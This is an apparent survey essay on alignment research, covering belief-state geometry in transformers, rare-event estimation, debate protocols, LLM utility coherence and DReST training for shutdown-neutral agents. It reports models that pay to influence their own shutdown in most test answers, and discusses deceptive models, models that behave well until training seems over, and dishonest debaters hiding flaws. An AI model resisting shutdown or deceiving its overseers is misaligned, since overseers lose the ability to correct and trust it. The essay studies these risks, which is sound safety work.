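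Even if the tokens are readable, the argument covers less than it may seem to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, on standard conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems, including planning in a world with chance events, so a long and intricate plan should leave traces in the text. But a model may not need many steps in a row to decide to slant an answer, and it can do a lot of computation in 11,662 steps of arithmetic. The theory also concerns where intermediate results have to go, and it doesn't guarantee that the words around them are honest.

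### Beliefs about hidden states

Limits on what transformers can compute hold for any weights. A theory can also predict what training will put into the weights, and researchers can then test the prediction by examining a trained network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that is older than the transformer.

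Suppose a hidden process with a few internal states produces a stream of tokens. An observer who knows how the process works, but can't see its state, should hold a probability for each state and update the probabilities after every token. The set of probabilities is a belief state, written η. For each token *x*, the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ lists the chance of emitting *x* and moving from one given state to another. The new belief after seeing *x* is

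η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The top of the fraction works out how likely each new state is together with the token, and the bottom divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

One of their examples produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, each named after the token it produces next. An observer who joins at an unknown moment starts by assigning each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1.

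- If the process was in S₀, it could not have produced a 1, so this contributes nothing.
- If it was in S₁, it was certain to produce a 1 and is now in S_R. This contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- If it was in S_R, it had an even chance of producing a 1 and is now in S₀. This contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives the new belief of 1/3 for S₀, 0 for S₁ and 2/3 for S_R. If the next token is another 1, only S_R could have produced it, so the process is now in S₀, and the observer knows the state of the process from then on.

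Belief states can differ even when they give the same forecast for the next token. After "01" the process must be in S_R, and the next digit is a coin toss. After "10" it is equally likely to be in S₀ or S₁, and the next digit is again a coin toss. But in the first case the two digits after the coin toss will certainly be 0 and then 1, and in the second case they may not be. An observer who kept only the next-token forecast couldn't tell these cases apart and would predict later digits less well.

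With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For some processes, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on only the tokens from one such process, called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. They then ran the transformer on all possible inputs and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream each time. They used ordinary linear regression to look for a flat projection of those numbers that matched the correct belief states, and the projection showed the predicted fractal.

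A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't there, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the projection on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each input was paired with the wrong one, the projection put everything near the middle of the triangle.

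A second process tests the claim about information beyond the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third determined by the first two, and it has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token forecasts. Here no single layer fully represented the belief states, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31).

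According to the underlying theorem, a recurrent network must keep all information from the past that bears on the future in order to predict as well as possible. For transformers, which can look back at the whole text, Shai and colleagues treat the same claim as a hypothesis, and their experiments support it. The theory also doesn't require a network to represent the beliefs linearly. Someone at a hackathon chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the 36-state process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so researchers needed experiments to discover that ordinary training produces a linear representation.

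The processes had only three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Belief states for natural language would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could hold at most a compressed version of them. Nobody can compute the correct belief states to compare it with. Shai and colleagues also showed only that the residual stream represents belief states, and did not find the mechanism that updates them.

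This work is prosaic in a weaker sense than the results on transformer limits. Shai and colleagues expect the same geometry in other architectures trained to predict what comes next, and another hackathon project found it in recurrent networks. The theory assumes training by prediction, so it would still apply if developers replaced the transformer but kept that training method.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

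Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting. This fails when the misbehaviour is very rare. If a network does something terrible on one input in a billion, the chance of seeing it in 65,536 runs is about one in 15,000. The count will almost certainly be zero, as it would be if the true rate were one in a billion billion.

Rare failures matter because a popular model answers far more queries than anyone can test, and because people who try to break it will look for the inputs that cause failures. In the worst case, a model behaves well unless it detects signs that training is over.

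Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work done at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. They took transformers with one, two and four layers and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of Python code or English words in random order. They asked how likely each model was to rank a given token highest. To get the true answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and kept tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

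Two of the methods use importance sampling: they draw inputs from a different distribution, where the rare event is common, and then correct for the difference. If the new distribution produces some input 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance is given a weight of one thousandth. The simpler method treats the positions in the input as independent and makes each token more likely if, on average, it pushes the model towards the target output. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can account for combinations of tokens, as when an output appears only if the last two tokens match.

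The other two methods do not search for an input that triggers the event. The better one, which Wu and Hilton call quadratic logit decomposition, records the network's final vector on *n* ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one for the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two parts were independent. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick avoids the need to check them all. The remaining method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

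The two importance sampling methods did best, with the simpler one ahead on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in the methods that performed worse. Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour, and training a model on such inputs is adversarial training, which developers already do. Neither can help when nobody can find such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

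In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticized both the scoring and the methods. Because their loss function is undefined when an estimate is zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate probabilities because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

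Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and a method that approaches the rare event in stages, just as nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a billion. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, their method beat the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

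### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants a method between sampling and proof. The basic idea, set out by Christiano and two colleagues in 2022, is to presume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. They know how quickly primes thin out, and they see no obvious reason why two neighbouring odd numbers can't both be prime. Such an estimate can be wrong, but ARC conjectures that if it is badly wrong, there is a structural reason, and that someone who knows the reason can correct the estimate. A heuristic explanation is an account of this structure that makes the estimate accurate.

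The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports that the group reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for random networks of any architecture, there is a way to estimate their average behaviour from the weights that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

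The method has to be "mechanistic", though Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of the term. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour, an assumption that a deceptive model would exploit.

The main result so far is about MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a known distribution of inputs and work out the distribution of the network's internal values layer by layer, without running the network on any input. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who wrote the paper with Hilton.) They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second describe how values vary together,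 and the third and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping track of higher cumulants takes more computation but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

For a network *n* neurons wide with a fixed number of layers, this method provably reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes independent random weights, normally distributed inputs and polynomial activation functions.

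In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used more realistic activation functions and a width of 256. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same amount of arithmetic, and with four layers, between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. Two adjustments in the algorithm came from the proof's error analysis. As the theory predicted, when the researchers removed these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

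The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times too small to detect with that many samples, with a typical error under 30%. As a proof of concept, the researchers also trained a small network to imitate another by reducing the method's estimate of the error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

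None of this yet applies to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first case in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if ARC could also show how to update the estimate after each step of training, it would have an estimate for the finished network. ARC expects the updating to be much harder, since training can make particular high-order patterns important and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of criticisms by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, a commenter describes the current plan, in which the estimator works on a random network by itself but is also given an explanation of the structure when the network is structured.

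Winer uses an idea from cryptography to explain why researchers might watch a network train when they could examine its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would show. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still understand it.

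Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that it has spent little time on how to specify the behaviour it wants. ARC also hopes for a tool that detects outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but Winer says nobody there seems able to explain in detail how it would work.

Christiano went back to running ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding those explanations is about as easy as training the networks. If ARC's approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months. He says its researchers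 already use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of the work.

In the same post, Christiano says his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment describes AI in 2026 well, though he thinks he underrated scientific understanding when he wrote it. He also calls ARC's approach a backup plan in case "more prosaic methods" fail, using "prosaic" to mean something like "ordinary". By his own 2016 definition, ARC's work is as prosaic as any, because its purpose is to explain networks trained by gradient descent. Shallow Review, an online survey, classifies the agenda as theory in its entry *Heuristic explanations*.

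### Guarantees for debate

The theory of debate hardly involves neural networks. It models the two debaters as algorithms with limited computing time, and its theorems would hold for debaters of any design. Debate counts as prosaic because it is meant to supply the easily calculated reward that Christiano found lacking in 2016. Each debater's reward is whether the judge picked that debater as the winner.

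Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with an argument from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time who hears from one adviser can reliably solve the problems in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check. If two advisers argue against each other and both play perfectly, the same judge can solve every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, including who wins certain games with many moves.

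The judge can do this because the debaters narrow the question. One debater backs up a claim with several smaller claims, the other picks the one it disputes, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge follows a single path through a tree of arguments that could be too big to read in full.

In the same paper, two systems took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right much more often than when it saw pixels chosen at random. This showed that the game can work in a very simple case, but not that it works for arguments in words.

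Perfect play is a lot to assume. It requires the honest debater to find the flaw in any bad argument, however much computation that takes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the trouble with an example about prime numbers that goes back to Beth Barnes. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. To back this up, the debater divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that each range contains none. If the ranges stop at the number's square root, exactly one of these claims is false. To pick it out, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factor is, which for a large enough number is infeasible. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, and doesn't need to. An honest opponent who guesses will be wrong 99 times out of 100. (A quick test for primes exists, so nobody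 needs a debate about them, but other questions may have no such shortcut.)

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The original guarantee still holds mathematically, since a perfect player would find the factor, but it no longer provides much information about debaters that people could build.

The 2025 protocol gives the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims, as before. The estimator only has to give a probability that each claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities, and the debate moves on to that claim, with rewards in every round.

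In the prime number example, the estimator can give all hundred claims the same high probability, a little below certainty. The prover can gain from a challenge only if it knows which claim deserves a different probability, and it can't tell the claims apart any better than the estimator can. So the dishonest side gains nothing by hiding the flaw where neither side can find it. The proof makes this precise with computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography that means no feasible computation can tell two things apart. The proof guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent.

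The guarantee holds only if the arguments are stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims are slightly off. Some sound arguments are unstable. In a mathematical proof with a thousand steps, every step has to be right, so small doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the result. An estimator who can't check the steps can't tell a correct proof of this kind from one with a well-hidden mistake, so an honest prover may lose with it. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence can survive small errors. The theorem can't show which kind of argument people would need when supervising a very capable AI, or whether training would produce debaters that play well enough for the guarantee to apply. Answering these questions requires experiments on real debates.

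## Experiments that test ideas from agent foundations

Some researchers in agent foundations say they study agents that exist today, including people, animals, and things that are agents to some degree, such as markets, large organisations and language models. In their view, theorists mostly describe perfect reasoners because nobody has the mathematics for messier ones yet, much as a mechanics course starts with frictionless surfaces. Others defend the field as preparation for far more capable systems, for which today's intuitions may be of little use. They can discount a failed test on a language model more easily than people who think language models are part of the subject.

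Both groups can at least look at the results, because researchers have now tested several ideas that began with idealised agents.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Much of the theory describes an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The usual argument for this description starts from the idea that an agent's preferences should be consistent. If an agent prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, it will pay a little to swap *z* for *y*, again to swap *y* for *x*, and again to swap *x* for *z*, which leaves it with *z* again and less money.

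Preferences without such cycles are transitive. They are also complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. When preferences over a list of outcomes are both transitive and complete, some utility function describes them exactly. If the agent's preferences over gambles also meet a few further conditions, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, though the utility numbers don't have to exist anywhere inside it.

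In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models fit this description. They drew up a list of 500 briefly described outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

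Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while *y* has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. Fitting the model means looking for the values of μ and σ that best match all the observed choices. If the preferences are incoherent, no values will match well, and the fitted utilities will be bad at predicting choices that the researchers held back.

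More capable models expressed firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. Cycles were also rarer. If a model's preference within each pair were random, one in four triples of outcomes would form a cycle, but fewer than 1% did for the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues found similar trends for gambles. A perfectly consistent agent should value an even chance of $100 or nothing halfway between how it values each outcome, and larger models came closer to this. Larger models were also more consistent when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the values they gave to individual candidates winning. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option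 more than 60% of the time.

GPT-4o fit the ideal less well when choosing between $1,000 now and other sums later. Its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do. Someone who discounts the future this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A fully consistent agent would not change its mind just because time had passed, so the same model can rank outcomes coherently and still depart from the theory when it has to compare dates.

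Critics soon pointed out that, for several questions, the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. The experimenters had partly guarded against this by averaging over both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. But averaging also hides the size of the effect. A model that picks *x* 95% of the time when *x* comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second has the same average, 70%, as a model that picks *x* 70% of the time in either position. Defenders replied that order is just another source of the variation that σ is meant to capture. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't help much in predicting a single decision, where the options appear in only one order and that order may determine the choice.

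Another objection was that the questions came with almost no context. A model might rank things differently in the middle of a long conversation or when told to play a role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) supports this with evidence that the deployment setting changes how a model ranks countries. The most striking numbers in *Utility Engineering* were exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's fitted utilities, for example, implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If rankings of countries change with the setting, it is risky to treat such a number as a fixed property of the model.

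The basic result has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven of them, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But outcomes that a model ranked highly did not work as incentives.

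Other follow-ups give similar evidence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stated preferences, which a model reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which its actions show. It describes related work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who compared the two and found only moderate internal coherence. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state nearly identical values but often don't act on them.

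Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested amounts as well as rankings, though they asked models about a person's preferences, not their own. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $20. The models' answers didn't follow this kind of arithmetic, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. Rankings can be consistent when amounts aren't, which is a reason to trust the ordering in *Utility Engineering* more than the exchange rates.

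So the theory describes quite well how large language models answer forced choices. These experiments give much weaker support to the stronger idea that a utility function guides what an agent does.

### Newcomb's problem as an exam question

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The player chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes.

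Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A player who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the visible $1,000, or $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. The opaque box is already full or empty, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so this theory recommends taking both.

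Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades without agreeing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that many of them hold strong opinions about which theory handles it best without specifying how to measure performance. People who take one box win more on average. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards a disposition to choose irrationally, and that the reward doesn't make the choice rational.

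Language models, unlike people, can realistically face a nearly perfect predictor, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on the problem beforehand and see what it does. Two instances of one model are also close to the exact copies in Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 prisoner's dilemma example.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like these. Some are capability questions, which have a right answer that every school of decision theory accepts. Others are attitude questions, on which the schools disagree, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself whose move is still hidden. They found that attitudes differed a lot between models, and that models with better scores on the capability questions tended to lean towards evidential decision theory.

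This lean does not show that better reasoning favors that side. Models learn from text in which people argue about Newcomb's problem, and a model that understands those arguments better may also repeat whichever view is more common online. Answering an exam question about the two boxes is also different from actually having to make the choice.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies something a little closer to behaviour. Its main finding is that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. It uses the Newcomb questions partly to measure how similar two agents are, by the share of questions they answer the same way. Two agents answering at random would agree on about 34.1% of the questions, so a score near that level is not evidence of similarity.

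In a prisoner's dilemma, an evidential reasoner should care how similar the other player is to it. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same move. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal reasoner defects whatever *p* is, because its move can't change the other player's.

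Evidential reasoning therefore predicts that cooperation increases with similarity. But people also tend to favour others who resemble them, without using any decision theory, and models may have learned this from human writing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling a model that its partner resembles it in some way that doesn't affect how either of them decides. If cooperation rose just as much, the model's behaviour would be closer to loyalty than to evidential reasoning. The agreement rate is also not the same as *p*, since two models could give the same answers to most exam questions and still play differently.

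### Training agents not to care when they stop

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal while it is running, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Several theorems make this precise, but Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that they all assume the agent's preferences are complete. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences.

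The agent should have preferences between runs of the same length, such as collecting more coins in ten steps rather than fewer. It should have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it would choose it every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

Lacking a preference is different from being exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a short run with one coin and a long run with three, and someone then adds a second coin to the short run. An indifferent agent would now always choose the short run, because the extra coin breaks the tie. Thornley's agent still chooses at random, even though it would always take two coins over one in runs of equal length, so no single utility function can describe its choices.

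An agent that picks at random between stopping and carrying on can be safer than it sounds, because agents in the real world can rarely choose how long they run. They can only change the odds, usually by spending time or resources. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proved that the gap in preferences, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, which means roughly that it never gives anything up to shift probability between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would have no reason to spend time or resources resisting shutdown. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent with the gap but without neutrality to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from capable agents, but call this somewhat speculative.

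To produce the gap, they designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't tell which round it is in. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *N* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* removes the built-in advantage of longer runs. Because λ is between 0 and 1, the reward shrinks as the agent keeps choosing the same length.

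If λ = 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, (*i* − 1)/*k* is 1 before the third round. If the agent chose the long run in both earlier rounds, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember what it did last time, so the best it can do is choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that earns the highest expected reward does both.

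The first tests of DReST used gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main example, the game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer game. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time. They took the most valuable coin when they pressed it and the second most valuable when they didn't, and they learned about as fast as the ordinary agents.

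In practice, nobody will know *m* exactly for a complicated task, so the researchers left out the division by *m* and varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. With λ at 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. An even split scores 1 on this scale, but 0.5 is a looser standard than it looks, since an agent that picks the same length 89% of the time reaches it. Thornley and colleagues argue that even a fairly biased chooser should refuse to give anything up to change the odds of each length, and that lowering λ would allow for bigger errors in *m*.

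These agents used a lookup table and trained separately on each map, so they couldn't show whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 maps and tested them on 200 new ones. These networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with zero for networks trained with an ordinary reward. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, by 11% with one training algorithm and 17% with another. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from memorising the training maps.

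Their first attempt with a language model seemed to go even better, with a neutrality of 0.96. But they later found that the order of the options had partly caused the result, the same problem that critics had raised about *Utility Engineering*. If the order changes between questions, a model that tends to pick "(b)" can appear to choose randomly about shutdown. In the October 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the researchers started again with four models, randomised the order, and had the models reason before answering.

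The new training questions describe a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose when it will be shut down and how good its work will be. DReST training raised neutrality on unfamiliar kinds of task from between 0.03 and 0.23 to between 0.65 and 0.88. The models almost always chose the better work for the shutdown time they had picked. Nearly all of the randomness in their choices remained when the researchers kept the options in a fixed order.

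Thornley had proved on paper that the gap in preferences leads to neutrality, and a separate test checked this step with questions of a kind the models had never trained on. In one question, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give its work a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the lost time lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Running the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score would run it. A neutral model would refuse, because the script lowers the score whether the shutdown comes early or late.

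The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model gave up points to influence shutdown. For a fully neutral model, every percentage would be zero. In the "small gain" questions, influencing shutdown raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
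| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

All four models moved in the direction the theory predicts on questions unlike those in training. But they are still far from neutral, and on the main test each still paid to influence its shutdown most of the time.

The researchers have some good evidence that DReST didn't simply make the models more random about everything, which would pull any rate towards 50%. When influencing shutdown improved the work and had no downside, the models did it in at least 95% of answers, and when it lowered the expected score, they did it in at most 8%. On the small-gain questions, Qwen3-14B went from 62.1% before any training to 44.6%, and added randomness alone can't push a rate past 50%. Granite only just crossed 50% and the other two models didn't, so the evidence is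 strongest for Qwen.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal sacrifices too much even if it works. He compares it to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best within each possible run length but ignores that a longer run might let it do far more good. Thorstad points out that the agent will still choose at random however large designers make the prize for a longer run.

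The experiments' measure of usefulness can't detect that loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning of "useful", and that scoring agents on total coins would reward them for prolonging their runs. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, but the experiments so far haven't tested this. The script question gives a small example of the loss: a neutral model gives up 0.4 points of expected score. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely capable agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the case for worrying about that is weaker than its supporters believe.

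There are also gaps on the safety side. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender conceded that the proposal alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents if doing so looks worthwhile at every run length. The defender answered that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. The language models were also answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, which is a reason for caution because the follow-ups to *Utility Engineering* found that models often state one preference and act on another.

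### Do different minds find the same concepts?

A litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict how it will affect them. John Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions. He hypothesizes that the world is full of them, and that many different kinds of mind learning about it will settle on roughly the same ones, including everyday human concepts such as "tree". If this is true, an AI system would probably have its own version of many of the concepts people need to tell it what they want.

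Before training anything, researchers running a direct test would have to use the rules of an environment to work out which summaries carry the information that matters at a distance. They would then train very different kinds of learners in that environment and check whether the predicted summaries appear inside them. The experiments on belief states have this form, since theory predicted the shape before anyone looked for it in the network, but that theory is about optimal prediction, not about which concepts minds share.

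*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) comes close in another way. The researchers built tasks on small boards from abstractions they had chosen, such as a pyramid. For each abstraction, they also generated "metamers", boards with similar statistical features that didn't come from the abstraction. They then trained neural network agents on the abstract boards. For some abstractions, the agents did at least as well on the metamers as on new abstract boards, which suggests that they had learned the statistical features that go with the abstraction rather than the abstraction itself.

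If the hypothesis covers all learners, these agents look like a counterexample. Wentworth could reply that the agents were small, that the boards were much simpler than the real world, and that the researchers picked the abstractions without showing that these were natural in his sense. These are reasonable replies, so a better experiment would have to derive the natural abstraction from the environment and specify in advance how capable a learner must be for the prediction to apply.

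Other evidence is encouraging but indirect. In *Shared Visual Abstractions* (2019), neural networks trained on photographs produced simplified drawings of the classes they had learned to recognise. Networks with other architectures also recognised the drawings, even when they had trained on unknown datasets, and people could reliably match the drawings to their labels. The networks and the people therefore had something in common, but people had chosen the labels, so the networks were trained to sort the world in a human way. A learner that arrived at the same classes without labels would be better evidence.

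Researchers can also give the same inputs to two networks and measure whether both treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. However, two networks may score high on such measures because they learned from the same material. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different language models became more alike as the models became more capable, which they attributed to overlapping training data. Agreement that comes from shared data doesn't show that the models are right about the world. Similarity is stronger evidence if the models have very different data, architectures and training goals, and strongest if someone predicted what the shared structure would be.

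### From one model to agents in general

The coin-collecting networks count against the claim that no agent can be competent unless its preferences are complete. They had no preference between longer and shorter runs, yet on unfamiliar maps they beat ordinary networks at collecting the coins available to them. A theorist could reply that a network on a five-by-five map isn't capable enough to count, and that may be true. But if the theorist gives this reply after every failure and never says how capable an agent must be, the claim can't be tested.

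Many of the field's claims describe tendencies rather than universal rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence is about "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so one agent that doesn't protect itself wouldn't refute it. To test a tendency, researchers need a sample of agents, and the available sample is poor. The 23 models in *Utility Engineering* are all neural networks that learned from human text, much of it the same text, so they aren't independent. They may grow more coherent because capable agents generally do, or because they are getting better at imitating people's opinions. Researchers might be able to tell which by training a capable system on something other than human writing, but not by adding ten more language models.

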